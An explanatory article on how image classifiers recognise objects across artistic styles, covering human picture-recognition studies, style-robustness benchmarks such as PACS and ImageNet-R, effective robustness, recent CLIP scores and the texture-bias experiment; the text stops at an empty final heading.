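# How well image classifiers recognise objects across artistic styles, depictions and viewpoints

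## What changes when an object is drawn instead of photographed?

An image classifier is a program that takes in the pixels of an image and returns a label for what it shows, such as "horse" or "teapot". Phones use classifiers to sort photo albums, museums use them to search collections, and online platforms use them to filter uploads. Most classifiers have learned mainly from photographs. Given a painting, a woodcut or a sketch, many return the wrong label for an object that a small child would name at once.

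Here, a depiction is the way an image shows an object, for example as a photograph, an oil painting, a cartoon or a line drawing. A rendition is any image of an object that is not a photograph or a photorealistic picture.

### From pixels to labels

A computer stores a colour image as a list of numbers. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size in this field, has three numbers per pixel (for red, green and blue), so 150,528 in all. A classifier is a function that takes such a list and returns one of a fixed set of labels. Its builders choose a general form with millions of adjustable values, and a training procedure then runs through labelled examples, gradually adjusting those values so that the classifier makes fewer mistakes.

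Boulton and Hall describe image classification geometrically in *Under Material Skin Lie the Bones of Identity*. If each pixel value is a coordinate, every possible image is a point in a space with very many dimensions. Training places boundaries in that space, with horses mostly on one side and teapots on the other. After that, the program no longer needs the training images. It classifies a new picture by working out which region the picture's point falls in.

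To test a classifier, researchers hold some labelled images back from training and count how often the program's first guess is correct. They call this share top-1 accuracy. In symbols, if *f* is the classifier and *P* is the process that produced the images *x* with their labels *y*, the test estimates

Acc_P(*f*) = Pr[ *f*(*x*) = *y* ], with (*x*, *y*) coming from *P*.

The training distribution, *P*, is loosely the kinds of image in the training collection and the proportions in which they occur. Hall, Cai and colleagues (2015) point out in *Cross-depiction problem* that algorithms usually assume training and test data share one distribution, and that real applications may break this assumption. When they do, the test images come from a different distribution, *Q*. This is called distribution shift, and under it a high Acc_P does not guarantee any minimum Acc_Q. For example, a score of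 98% on held-back photographs measures accuracy only on photographs of that sort.

A classifier trained on photographs can be much less accurate on drawings. Around 2020, Boulton and Hall put the best recognition rates on photographs at about 98% across hundreds of classes, but below 60% on images in a style of depiction absent from the training data. Both figures predate the web-trained models described below.

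Computer vision also separates classification from detection. Classification means deciding whether an image contains an object of some class. Detection means finding where the object is, usually by drawing a box around each one found. For a painting of a hunt with eleven small horses in the background, a classifier can be right with the single word "horse", while a detector has to find all eleven. Hall and colleagues follow everyday speech in calling both tasks recognition, but a good result in classification does not guarantee one in detection.

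The term "out-of-distribution" causes a different confusion. Researchers apply it to test images of a kind that was absent or very rare in training, but they use it for two different goals. Work on "out-of-distribution detection" aims to flag such images, while work on "out-of-distribution generalisation" aims to name the objects in them. A program that flags a woodcut of a horse as unlike its training images may be useful, but it has not identified the horse. Progress on one goal is therefore poor evidence about the other. The two may even conflict, because a model that represents drawn and photographed horses in the same way gives a detector less information for distinguishing them.

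### Convolutional networks, transformers and CLIP

Convolutional neural networks became prominent in 2012 with the model AlexNet. A convolutional network slides small filters, typically three pixels by three, across the image and records where each filter's pattern occurs. Later layers combine these records into patterns that cover larger areas, and the last layers use these to choose a label. The filters and the final decision rule are learned together during training, whereas people had to design them in earlier systems.

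The vision transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2020, cuts an image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers). An operation called attention then updates each patch's vector with information from all the others. Distant parts of the image can therefore affect one another from the first layer, whereas in a convolutional network they can do so only after several layers.

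CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, differs mainly in its training. One of its two networks turns an image into a vector, and the other turns a caption into a vector of the same length. OpenAI trained the two together on 400 million captioned images from the web, so that each image's vector ended up close to its own caption's vector and far from those of other captions.

A model of this kind can sort images into classes it wasn't trained to tell apart, which researchers call zero-shot classification. The user writes one caption per class, such as "a photo of a horse" and "a photo of a zebra", and the model picks the caption whose vector makes the smallest angle with the image's vector. With the captions "a sketch of a horse" and "a sketch of a zebra", the same model classifies sketches. Captioned images on the web include clip art and paintings as well as photographs, so it is often hard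 to tell which kinds of depiction are absent from such a model's training data.

### One horse, four depictions

Suppose a photographer, an oil painter, a cartoonist and a five-year-old each make a picture of a brown horse standing side-on in a field. The table shows what happens to the cues that a viewer or a program might use to recognise it.

| Depiction | Colour | Texture | Outline | Arrangement of parts |
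|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | True to the light of the day | Hair, hide and grass | Exact, though shadow and clutter may break it | As seen from the camera's position |
| Oil painting | Roughly kept; the palette may shift it | Brushstrokes and canvas in place of hair | Usually kept, sometimes blurred away | Kept |
| Cartoon | Flat areas, possibly blue or purple | Gone | A heavy line, with exaggerated curves | Mostly kept, with altered proportions |
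| Child's drawing | Whichever crayon was at hand | Wax on paper | Crude, often wrong | Head joined to body, legs below; distances unreliable |

When an object is drawn instead of photographed, texture is the first feature to be lost, and colour is the next to become unreliable. Outlines usually last longer, but Hall and colleagues mention Turner's paintings as pictures in which a program would find few discernible edges. Even the arrangement of an object's parts can change, as when an animated dog walks upright.

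A child's drawing preserves very little except which parts join. Boulton and Hall cite the art theorist John Willats, according to whom objects in children's drawings stay recognisable as long as the connections and spatial relations between their parts hold. Hall and colleagues similarly observe that anyone can tell that a set of children's drawings shows people, although the drawings hardly resemble photographs of people and differ widely from one another.

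A recogniser needs more than the configuration of an object's parts (their spatial arrangement, as distinct from what each part looks like). Hall and colleagues concede that a zebra and a horse look largely identical except for their texture. A program that ignored texture would cope better with the crayon horse but misclassify every zebra. Configuration may narrow the choice to a few animals, and surface detail may then decide between them.

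### The cross-depiction problem

Peter Hall's group at the University of Bath uses the term "cross-depiction problem" for the difficulty of recognising an object whether it is photographed, painted, drawn or carved in wood. Hall once showed his young children a simple drawing of a giraffe, made up of bright areas and black lines, and they later recognised the real giraffe at the zoo without trouble. In 2015, Hall and his colleagues knew of no algorithm, including deep learning, that could do the same.

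They ask which properties of an object class stay constant, or nearly so, when the depiction changes, which is more demanding than asking for higher accuracy on art. The question separates the attributes that recognition needs from those that are merely sufficient for it. The look of a horse's coat may be enough to recognise a horse in photographs, but people do not need it, since they can recognise a horse in a few pen strokes. The group's own experiments, on the recognition methods of the time, led them to favour the spatial relations between parts.

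One alternative is to train on examples of every style, but Hall and colleagues object in principle because the range of possible depictions has no clear limit. Boulton and Hall add two practical problems. The collection would need a balanced number of images in each depiction, whereas existing collections contain far more photographs than artwork, and it was unclear where the extra artwork would come from. Finding artwork is now less of a problem because images can be gathered from the web, as they were for CLIP's training set, though that set was not balanced across depictions.

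Recognising objects however they are depicted is useful mainly for search. Someone who submits a photograph of the Queen of England should get back every portrait of her, including the low-relief profile on a postage stamp, and the creative industries hold large archives that mix every kind of depiction. The Bath group also links recognition to picture-making, arguing that people tend to draw what they know of an object. Children draw the eyes at the top of the head and give a car all four wheels, and art schools use life-drawing classes to train adults out of the habit.

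### A child who had hardly seen a picture

Comparisons between people and classifiers often assume that people need no practice with drawings. The best-known evidence for this comes from one boy, described by Hochberg and Brooks (1962) in *Pictorial Recognition as an Unlearned Ability*. His parents taught him words using only toys and other solid objects, kept pictures away from him as far as they could, and never named a picture in his hearing. He still saw a Japanese print on a wall at home, billboards on the highway, and a decal of babies on his high chair. Six times in all, he also came across a picture book, which someone took away, or glimpsed the label on a jar of baby food.

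The arrangement lasted until he was 19 months old, when he had begun to look for pictures. He saw a horse on a television in the next room and shouted "dog". At about the same time, he pointed to the decal and said "baby". His parents could not have kept ignoring such remarks for long, so the testing began.

The experimenters showed the toddler 21 pictures on small cards, one at a time, and recorded what he said. With one exception, he saw the line drawing of an object before any photograph of it, so he could not carry the name over from the photograph. Because a toddler's speech is hard to score, two judges who had not been at the tests first listened to recordings of him naming real objects, to get used to his pronunciation. They then listened to the test recordings and, working separately from a list of eight possible names, identified the objects they thought he was looking at. For the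 line drawings alone, Hochberg and Brooks put the probability of the judges getting so many right by chance at well under 0.01.

In machine learning terms, the boy had labelled examples from one domain, solid objects, and passed a test in another, outline drawings, without any labelled drawings. The comparison slightly favours the child, because he had handled his toys and seen them move and turn, while a classifier typically gets still photographs. He had also glimpsed some pictures, and the result comes from only one child. Hochberg and Brooks acknowledge the earlier exposure but argue that the absence of any instruction still points to at least some innate ability.

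In *Pictorial Perception and Culture*, Deregowski (1972) disagreed with Hochberg and Brooks. He argued from experiments in Africa that people of different cultures perceive pictures differently and that picture perception requires some form of learning. The two positions may be closer than they seem, because Hochberg and Brooks had already noted that the one relevant African study available to them tested how people judged the positions of objects in pictorial space, not whether they could identify the objects.

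### Line drawings against colour photographs

The boy's performance shows how little training a person may need. Irving Biederman and Ginny Ju (1988) measured how well adults do after a lifetime of seeing pictures. Biederman (1987) had already described the main results. Participants saw slides of common objects for 50 to 100 milliseconds. Each object appeared both as a professional full-colour photograph and as a simplified line drawing of its major components. In three experiments, participants named the object as fast as they could; in a fourth, they judged whether it matched a name given beforehand.

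People recognised the photographs and drawings about equally well. They responded to the photographs 11 milliseconds faster on average, but with an error rate 3.9% higher. Biederman took this as support for his theory that people first recognise an object from its edges, which reveal a few simple volumes and how they fit together. In a related experiment, Biederman, Ju and Clapper removed parts of the drawings. The 48 participants saw each drawing for a tenth of a second. When a drawing showed only three or four of the six or nine components that the object needed to seem complete, they still named almost 90% of the objects correctly.

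Biederman and Ju also found no benefit from colour, even for objects they classed as having a characteristic one. This finding has held up less well. In *Color diagnosticity in object recognition*, Tanaka and Presnell (1999) asked 30 students to list the first visual features they thought of for each of 48 objects and to name its typical colour. Of the seven objects that Biederman and Ju had treated as strongly tied to a colour, only the banana qualified on the new measure. Fish, nail and fork were among the objects with the weakest ties. With a better-chosen set (lemons, fire engines, carrots), people recognised objects faster in their proper colour than in grey or the wrong colour. Colour made no difference for lamps and hammers.

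Other studies find an advantage for photographs themselves. Salmon, Matheson and McMullen (2014), in *Photographs of manipulable objects are named more quickly than the same objects*, had 46 people name 222 objects in both formats. People named objects that can be grasped and used with one hand faster from photographs, but format made no difference for the other objects. *Examining the influence of picture format on children’s naming responses* reviews earlier work, including one study in which people named colour photographs fastest, then greyscale photographs, then line drawings, and another in which correct colour and photographic detail each reduced both naming time and errors. *Effect of surface characteristics and style of production on naming and verification* reports that a drawing's line width and contrast also affect how long people take to name it.

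So it is too strong to claim that people recognise drawings and photographs equally well. Surface detail helps them with some objects, but its absence in a clear drawing mostly slows them down. None of these experiments found a drop like the one Boulton and Hall describe for machines, from 98% to below 60%. However, the experiments used easy, tidy pictures of familiar things, so they don't show how reliably adults would name the objects in a cubist still life or a five-year-old's drawing of a farmyard.

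It is also not settled why people can recognise objects from a few lines. A common explanation is that artists put lines where a real scene would have edges, so the drawing excites the same edge-sensitive cells in the visual cortex. Aaron Hertzmann's *The Role of Edges in Line Drawing Perception* (2021) objects that edge detection on real images sometimes produces nothing like a plausible line drawing. In *Why Do Line Drawings Work?* (2020), he proposes that people see a line drawing as an approximate, realistic rendering of a three-dimensional scene under a particular kind of material and lighting. Brain imaging does not obviously favour either account. *Learning More by Seeing Less* (2025) cites a 2011 study in which line drawings evoked category-specific brain activity comparable to that evoked by colour photographs. If Hertzmann is right about edges, photographs passed through an edge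 detector would be an imperfect substitute for drawings.

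## How is robustness to style measured, and what do systems score now?

Testing a classifier's robustness to style requires labelled pictures made by people, because photographs put through an edge filter may not behave like drawings. Four such collections are common in the research. PACS and DomainNet each contain several styles, so researchers can train a model on some and test it on another. ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R are only for testing. They take their classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled web photographs whose standard version has 1,000 classes, and are used to measure how well a model trained on those photographs classifies artwork.

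### PACS and the held-out style

*Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2017) introduced PACS as a harder test of domain generalisation. A domain is a set of images that share a source or a style, and domain generalisation means performing well on a domain that contributed no images to training. Earlier tests used only photographs, and their domains differed in camera type or composition. Li and colleagues thought these tests were too easy. They also thought them poorly motivated, because people can collect more photographs of a kind they lack, while some styles of art may have too few examples to train a good model.

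PACS (photo, art painting, cartoon and sketch) has 9,991 images in seven classes: dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person. These are the classes shared by its sources, which were Google Images and three existing collections of photographs and sketches. According to *Fuse and Attend* (2022), PACS has 1,670 photographs, 2,048 paintings, 2,344 cartoons and 3,929 sketches. With only seven classes, random guessing is right about 14% of the time.

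Researchers score PACS with a protocol called leave-one-domain-out. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of training on photographs, paintings and cartoons and then testing on sketches. The experiment runs four times, so that each style takes a turn as the unseen one, and the usual headline figure is the plain average:

PACS score = ¼ Σ Acc_d(*f*₋d), summed over the four styles *d*,

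where *f*₋d is a model whose training left out style *d*. The table shows three sets of results, in per cent. The first two come from a comparison by Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, who took the AlexNet baseline from Li and colleagues and added a method that discourages a network from relying on small patches. The third is from *Frustratingly Simple Domain Generalization via Image Stylization* (2020), which describes training on images repainted in other styles.

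| Method | Photo | Art painting | Cartoon | Sketch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet baseline (2017) | 87.7 | 63.3 | 63.1 | 54.0 | 67.0 |
| AlexNet with a penalty on local patches (2019) | 89.6 | 66.3 | 68.3 | 64.1 | 72.1 |
| Training on stylised images (2020) | 96.3 | 84.6 | 78.8 | 78.9 | 84.6 |

The AlexNet baseline's 67% average gives each style equal weight, but sketches, its weakest style, make up 39% of the collection. Across all 9,991 images, its accuracy would be about 64%.

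The photo column is the least informative of the four. Wang and colleagues started from an AlexNet pretrained on ImageNet, which is standard practice, so the model had already seen photographs even when the PACS photographs were left out of training. There is a similar doubt about the stylised images in the last row, because the method took its styles from a separate collection of paintings and was then tested on paintings. This overlap seems to have mattered little, since taking styles from the benchmark's own domains gave almost the same results.

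Published PACS scores also differ for reasons unrelated to the method. Some researchers split the images randomly instead of using the official split, and some convert patches of the training images to greyscale, which could help with colourless sketches. When Wang and colleagues adopted such a set-up, the average for the method in the second row rose from 72.1% to 73.5%. Scores also depend on how researchers choose among training runs. If they keep the run that does best on the held-out style, they have used the test data to choose the model. *Fuse and Attend* therefore reports results under two selection rules.

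A good PACS score is limited evidence of how well a classifier trained only on photographs will handle other styles. A model tested on the PACS sketches has already trained on cartoons and paintings of the same seven classes. The protocol therefore measures how well a model extends to one more style after learning several, while a classifier trained only on photographs has to generalise further.

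### DomainNet and its doodles

Peng, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, built a much larger collection with 345 classes in six domains: clip art, infographics, paintings, photographs, sketches and quick doodles. They gathered the first five by typing a class name and a style into image search engines, such as "aeroplane painting". This produced 1.2 million images, many of them irrelevant. Twenty annotators spent about 2,500 hours removing the bad ones, keeping an image only if both annotators assigned to it agreed. This left about 423,500 images.

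If two people did look at all 1.2 million images, they had less than four seconds for each. That is enough time to spot an image with no aeroplane in it, but perhaps not to notice a photograph of a painted aeroplane among the paintings, so some images may be in the wrong domain.

The doodles came from Quick, Draw!, an online game in which players sketch a named object within a time limit. The game stores each stroke as a series of points, which Peng and colleagues joined into smooth curves. They took 500 doodles per class, 172,500 in all. The annotators checked the images from the web, but Peng and colleagues describe no similar check on the doodles, so some may be unfinished or impossible to recognise.

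Papers report different sizes for DomainNet. Peng and colleagues give 569,010 images in a table, but the two counts in their text add up to about 596,000. *Mutual Learning Network for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2020) gives 596,010, so 569,010 looks like a typo with two digits swapped. The domains also differ in size, with around 510 photographs per class but only about 150 pieces of clip art.

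DomainNet was designed for domain adaptation, which is easier than domain generalisation because the model can train on unlabelled images from the test style. Even with that help, the *Mutual Learning Network* method averaged only 44.3% over the six domains in 2020, 1.7 points better than the best method it was compared with. Random guessing among the 345 classes would score 0.3%. Researchers have since used DomainNet for domain generalisation as well, so a DomainNet score is hard to interpret without knowing whether the model saw the test style during training.

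### ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R

Wang and colleagues made ImageNet-Sketch to provide a sketch collection on the scale of ImageNet, with 50 images for each of the 1,000 classes. They searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by the class name, restricted the results to black and white, and downloaded 100 images per class. They then manually deleted irrelevant images and images of similar but different classes. Where fewer than 50 remained, they added flipped and rotated copies to reach 50.

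Because of these fillers, some classes have fewer than 50 independent drawings, and a model that fails on one drawing may also fail on its mirror image. The dataset's exact size is also slightly unclear. Wang and colleagues report how many images AlexNet classified correctly, and dividing that count by its accuracy gives a total of nearly 50,900 images instead of 50,000.

Basart, Hendrycks and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, also found mirrored duplicates, completely black images and a "pirate ship" class with the wrong contents when they reused the drawings. They left all of these out of their own collection, ImageNet-Renditions (ImageNet-R).

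ImageNet-R has 30,000 images in 200 of ImageNet's classes. Most come from Flickr searches for terms such as "cartoons", "graffiti", "embroidery", "origami", "tattoos" and "video game". Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk filtered the results, and graduate students then checked them. ImageNet's annotators were told to collect only photographs, not paintings or drawings, so ImageNet's training set should contain very few images of this kind.

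ImageNet-R counts sculptures, plush toys and plastic objects as renditions. An image of a plush elephant is usually an ordinary photograph with natural light and shadow, so it poses a different challenge from a line drawing of an elephant. The standard score combines all renditions, so it can hide a model's poor performance on drawings if the model improves on toys. ImageNet-R also overlaps with ImageNet-Sketch, so good results on both are not fully independent evidence. At 50 drawings per class, ImageNet-Sketch could have supplied up to 10,000 of the 30,000 images in ImageNet-R.

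| Benchmark | Images | Classes | Styles | Who selected the images | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 9,991 | 7 | 4 | Assembled from existing collections and web search | Few classes; "unseen" photographs are familiar from earlier training |
| DomainNet | About 596,000 | 345 | 6 | Two annotators per web image; no described check on doodles | Uneven domains; doodles of uncertain quality |
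| ImageNet-Sketch | About 50,000 | 1,000 | 1 | Cleaned by hand | Duplicates, black images, one wrong class |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 200 | Many, pooled | Paid workers, then graduate students | Photographed toys and line drawings share one score |

### Did a model's mistakes select the images?

A test made up only of images that one model got wrong is unfair to that model and similar ones. Similar models tend to make similar mistakes, so they would score badly on the test even if they were no worse in general. The makers of ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, deleted every image that a ResNet-50 (a widely used convolutional network with 50 layers) classified correctly (*Natural Adversarial Examples*, 2019).

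*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) shows how much this filter distorts the results. It plots many models' accuracy on ImageNet-A against their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Models with lower ordinary accuracy than ResNet-50 did hardly better than chance on ImageNet-A. Just above ResNet-50's level, the curve bends sharply upwards because the dataset's makers happened to use ResNet-50 as the filter.

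TensorFlow's dataset catalogue says that ImageNet-R also contains only images that ResNet-50 misclassified. This is almost certainly a mistake. Basart and colleagues describe filtering by people alone, and in their tests ResNet-50 classified 36.1% of ImageNet-R correctly. It should have scored close to zero on a set of its own failures. The catalogue's sentence also starts in the middle, as if copied from the entry for ImageNet-A.

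The accounts of PACS, DomainNet and ImageNet-Sketch don't mention filtering images by whether a classifier got them wrong either. But search engines determined which pictures the datasets' makers saw first, which may favour typical, well-labelled examples. That would make the tests a little easier for every model, without favouring one type of network.

### Matching the class list

A classifier's score on artwork should be compared with its score on photographs, and for ImageNet-R the choice of photographs makes a large difference. ResNet-50 gets 36.1% of ImageNet-R images right and about 76% of ordinary ImageNet test photographs. The gap of about 40 points does not compare like with like, because ResNet-50 chooses among all 1,000 classes for the photographs but only 200 for ImageNet-R, which is easier.

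Basart and colleagues therefore tested the same network on photographs from only those 200 classes, a subset they call ImageNet-200. ResNet-50 scored 92.1%, so its like-for-like drop in accuracy was 56 points. Using its score on all ImageNet classes as the baseline understates this drop by more than a quarter.

A network trained on 1,000 classes gives each image 1,000 scores, and some of the highest may belong to classes that ImageNet-R doesn't contain. The usual solution is to ignore the 800 scores for those classes and take the highest of the remaining 200, for both photographs and renditions. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes this procedure and points out that ImageNet-200 is only an approximate baseline, because its photographs aren't matched to particular paintings or tattoos. The subjects, backgrounds and poses may differ as well as the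 style.

ImageNet-Sketch covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so the ordinary ImageNet score is a suitable baseline for it. For PACS, Li and colleagues compared accuracy on an unseen style with the accuracy of a model trained on that style, which they treated as roughly the best a generalisation method could achieve. This helps to separate pictures that are hard in themselves from pictures that are merely unfamiliar, which none of the ImageNet comparisons can do.

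### Effective robustness

Models that do better on ordinary photographs usually do better on unusual images too. Even in a well-matched comparison, a new method may therefore score higher on artwork simply because it produces a better classifier overall. Taori and colleagues proposed effective robustness to separate this general improvement from gains specific to shifted images. It is a model's accuracy on shifted images beyond what its accuracy on ordinary photographs predicts.

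They began with 78 standard models, all trained on the usual ImageNet photographs without any special attempt at robustness. For each model they plotted accuracy on the ordinary test against accuracy on a shifted test, and fitted a curve β through the points. For any model *f*, the definition is then

ρ(*f*) = acc_shift(*f*) − β(acc_ordinary(*f*)).

A standard model lies close to the curve and has a ρ of about zero. A positive ρ means the model loses less accuracy than other models with similar accuracy on the standard test set.

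The curve becomes a straight line if both accuracies are first converted to logits, where logit(*p*) = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Going from 98% to 99% halves the number of errors, while going from 50% to 51% hardly changes it, and the logit scale treats the first step as much the larger one. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) uses Taori and colleagues' baseline results for this purpose, with average accuracy over a group of shifted ImageNet tests, and arrives at

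logit(β(*x*)) = 0.76 × logit(*x*) − 1.49.

The line fits the baseline models closely, with a correlation of 0.99.

The following example uses invented models but the real line. Suppose model A scores 80% on ordinary photographs and 45% on the shifted tests. The logit of 0.80 is ln 4, or 1.386. Multiplying by 0.76 and subtracting 1.49 gives −0.436, which converts back to an accuracy of 39.3%. Model A therefore has an effective robustness of 45 − 39.3 = 5.7 percentage points.

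| Invented model | Ordinary accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Predicted by β | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 45% | 39.3% | +5.7 |
| B | 90% | 52% | 54.5% | −2.5 |
| C | 85% | 46% | 45.7% | +0.3 |

Model B classifies the most shifted images correctly, but does worse on them than its ordinary accuracy would predict. B is still the better choice for sorting an art archive. Effective robustness is useful for checking whether a method has reduced a model's particular weakness on shifted images, but it doesn't show which model makes the fewest mistakes.

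Effective robustness can also rise when a method makes a model worse. Suppose A is model C after some extra training. Its effective robustness has risen by more than five points, but its accuracy has fallen on both tests. To catch such cases, Taori and colleagues add a second measure, relative robustness, which is the altered model's accuracy on the shifted test minus the original model's. Here it is 45 − 46 = −1 point. They regard a method as useful only if both measures are positive.

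Basart and colleagues found a similar result on ImageNet-R. Training a ResNet-50 to withstand adversarial attack shrank its accuracy gap between photographs and renditions from 56.0 to 43.5 points. But accuracy on renditions fell from 36.1% to 31.4%, and the gap narrowed only because accuracy on photographs fell much further.

Extra data does not guarantee effective robustness. Taori and colleagues found effective robustness of −0.23 points for one network trained on 300 million images and +2.1 points for another trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) makes the more general claim that more images of the same kinds move a model along the line but not above it.

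Conclusions about robustness depend on which tests define the shift. Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 models and found that training on more varied data was the only approach that helped with several natural shifts. But their natural shifts consisted of photographs and video frames, and their only test of style used ImageNet photographs repainted by an algorithm, which they counted as a synthetic shift. Basart and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion with ImageNet-R, where distorting the training images helped and about ten times more labelled ImageNet data raised accuracy by only 1.1 points. Both findings can be right because a method may help with drawings but not with photographs taken in a new country, so a claim that a model is "robust" needs to name the test.

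The line comes from models trained on ImageNet, which have an advantage on the ImageNet test. Models such as CLIP did not train on ImageNet's labels, so their ordinary accuracy may be comparatively low. Part of their apparent robustness could come from this lower starting point, and the formula cannot separate that part from the rest.

### Scores from 2019 to 2026

The table gives top-1 accuracy in per cent. The 2019 figure comes from Wang and colleagues, and the 2020 figures come from Basart and colleagues. The 2026 figures come from *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, in which Huang, Chen and colleagues retested one of the original CLIP models and more than 20 methods for improving it.

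| System | Training images | Tested | Ordinary photographs | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 2019 | – | – | 12.0 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 2020 | 92.1 (200 classes) | 36.1 | – |
| ResNet-50, two kinds of image distortion | ImageNet, distorted | 2020 | 92.0 (200 classes) | 46.8 | – |
| ResNeXt-101 | ImageNet | 2020 | – | 42.5 | – |
| ResNeXt-101 | 1 billion Instagram images, then ImageNet | 2020 | – | 75.8 | – |
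| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 400 million captioned web images | 2026 | 66.7 (1,000 classes) | 74.0 | 46.1 |
| Same CLIP, adapted with TPS | As above | 2026 | 70.3 (1,000 classes) | 79.3 | 50.3 |
| Same CLIP, adapted with OnZeta | As above | 2026 | 71.1 (1,000 classes) | 75.5 | 52.1 |

The largest jump on ImageNet-R came before CLIP. ResNeXt-101, a larger convolutional network, went from 42.5% to 75.8% after training on a billion Instagram images. Instagram has plenty of artwork, and Basart and colleagues couldn't inspect the images, so they could not say whether ImageNet-R was still a distribution shift for that model. The same doubt applies to CLIP, which was trained on web images that include art.

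CLIP scores 74.0% on renditions and 66.7% on photographs, but these figures aren't directly comparable because the first covers 200 classes and the second 1,000. Huang and colleagues report that CLIP's average score on ImageNet-R and three other shifted tests is 9.5 points below its ordinary ImageNet score. One of those tests, ImageNet-A, also has only 200 classes. The drop would probably be larger if the ImageNet score covered the same classes as each test.

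ImageNet-Sketch allows a cleaner comparison. CLIP's accuracy drops by about 21 points there but is still much higher than AlexNet's 12.0%, although AlexNet is a weak classifier by modern standards.

The last two rows show test-time adaptation, in which a program uses the unlabelled test images to adjust itself or its answers. TPS shifts the vectors that represent the class names, while OnZeta estimates how common each class is from the images it has seen so far. OnZeta added 6.0 points on sketches and 4.4 points on photographs, so most of the benefit was a general improvement in accuracy. The gap between the two narrowed only from 20.6 to 19.1 points. Another method, BCA, improved CLIP slightly on ImageNet-R but cut its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch to 35.8%.

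These 2026 results are for a model that OpenAI released in 2021, and ViT-B/16 was not its largest version at the time. They show the minimum that was possible in 2026 but are a poor guide to how well the best available systems performed. Multimodal chat models, which accept images and answer in words, are harder to include in such a table because the tester has to list the classes in the question or match a free answer to one of them. If a model answers "dog" for a drawing of an Afghan hound, the answer may count as right or wrong depending on the scoring rule.

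### Which styles remain hard?

Sketches are the most consistent weakness. Both AlexNet models scored lowest on them in PACS, and in the 2020 results, scores were about 79% on both sketches and cartoons, well below those on paintings. CLIP's 21-point loss on ImageNet-Sketch shows that training on web data had not removed the problem.

Clip art is also difficult. On Office-Home, a collection with 65 classes of everyday objects, the stylisation method scored 75.2% on photographs, 59.9% on art and 49.9% on clip art. Clip art often has clean outlines and bright colours, so abstraction seems to matter as well as missing colour, though differences in the objects shown in each style could also contribute.

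DomainNet's quick doodles have no colour or texture, their outlines are hurried, and a player may draw only the part of an object that seems most telling. Nobody is known to have screened them, so some errors will come from poor drawings rather than from the classifier. The comparison that Li and colleagues made for PACS would help here, because a model trained on doodles shows roughly how many of them contain enough information to be recognised.

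*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the original CLIP paper, reports that the model classified only 88% of handwritten digits correctly, and that a very simple classifier working directly on the pixels did better. CLIP's training set contained almost no similar images. The result hints at how web-trained models perform on pen strokes that are rare in their training data, but digits are not objects, so it is only indirect evidence about doodles.

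Neither Wang and colleagues nor Basart and colleagues tested how people score on the same pictures. Basart and colleagues instead cite Biederman and Ju, whose experiments used different pictures. The people who filtered ImageNet-R accepted every image in it, but agreeing that a picture shows a given class is easier than choosing the right name from 200.

People might score low on ImageNet-Sketch because they don't know the names of its classes, many of which are dog breeds. In an OpenAI study, people correctly named the breeds in 53.7% of photographs of cats and dogs, against 93.5% for CLIP. They could see the animals but didn't know the breeds. One example photograph per breed raised the human score to 75.7%, and nearly all of that gain was on images people had been unsure about. A fairer test would show people photographs and drawings of the same classes and measure how much less accurate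 they are on the drawings. Taori and colleagues cite a similar comparison between two sets of photographs, the original ImageNet test set and a later replica, in which people did about equally well on both.

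## Why do classifiers trained on photographs fail on drawings?

A drawing of an elephant usually keeps the trunk and the outline but leaves out the wrinkled grey skin. A classifier may fail on the drawing because it learned to recognise elephants by their skin. This explanation is the texture hypothesis, where texture means a surface pattern that looks much the same from place to place, such as fur or brickwork. According to the older shape hypothesis, a convolutional network combines edges into parts, such as wheels and windows, and then parts into whole objects, such as cars. If so, losing the texture should do little harm to recognition.

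### The cue-conflict experiment

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested the two hypotheses in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (CNNs are convolutional neural networks). They first turned photographs into black silhouettes and edge drawings and showed these to people and to four networks trained on ImageNet. The networks did much worse than people on the silhouettes and worse still on the edge drawings. This fits the texture hypothesis, but Geirhos and colleagues noted that networks tend to do badly on any unfamiliar kind of image. An edge drawing differs from a photograph in many ways besides its missing texture.

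They therefore made images with photographic detail in which shape and texture belonged to different classes. They used style transfer, a technique that repaints one image with the surface patterns of another, to make pictures such as a cat's outline covered in elephant skin. These 1,280 cue-conflict images were spread evenly over 16 categories. All four networks had correctly classified every source image, so any network that missed the cat had recognised it in the original photograph. ResNet-50 gave the cat with elephant skin a 64% probability of being an Indian elephant.

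Ten people saw the same images, each for a fifth of a second. After each image, a noise pattern appeared to limit further visual processing. They then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. They were asked to choose the object they saw and told that there was no right answer.

Geirhos and colleagues scored both groups by shape bias, which is how often a viewer follows shape when shape and texture point to different classes:

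shape bias = shape choices / (shape choices + texture choices)

Shape bias is the number of shape answers divided by the total number of shape and texture answers. If a network picks the shape class for 30 images, the texture class for 50 and something else for 20, its shape bias is 30/80, or 37.5%.

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, while the networks scored 42.9% (AlexNet), 31.2% (GoogLeNet), 22.1% (ResNet-50) and 17.2% (VGG-16). In a separate trial, people told to ignore shape and click on the texture still chose the shape a substantial share of the time. A network trained on another photograph collection, Open Images, behaved similarly to the others, so the networks' bias was not peculiar to ImageNet.

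### BagNet and the small patch

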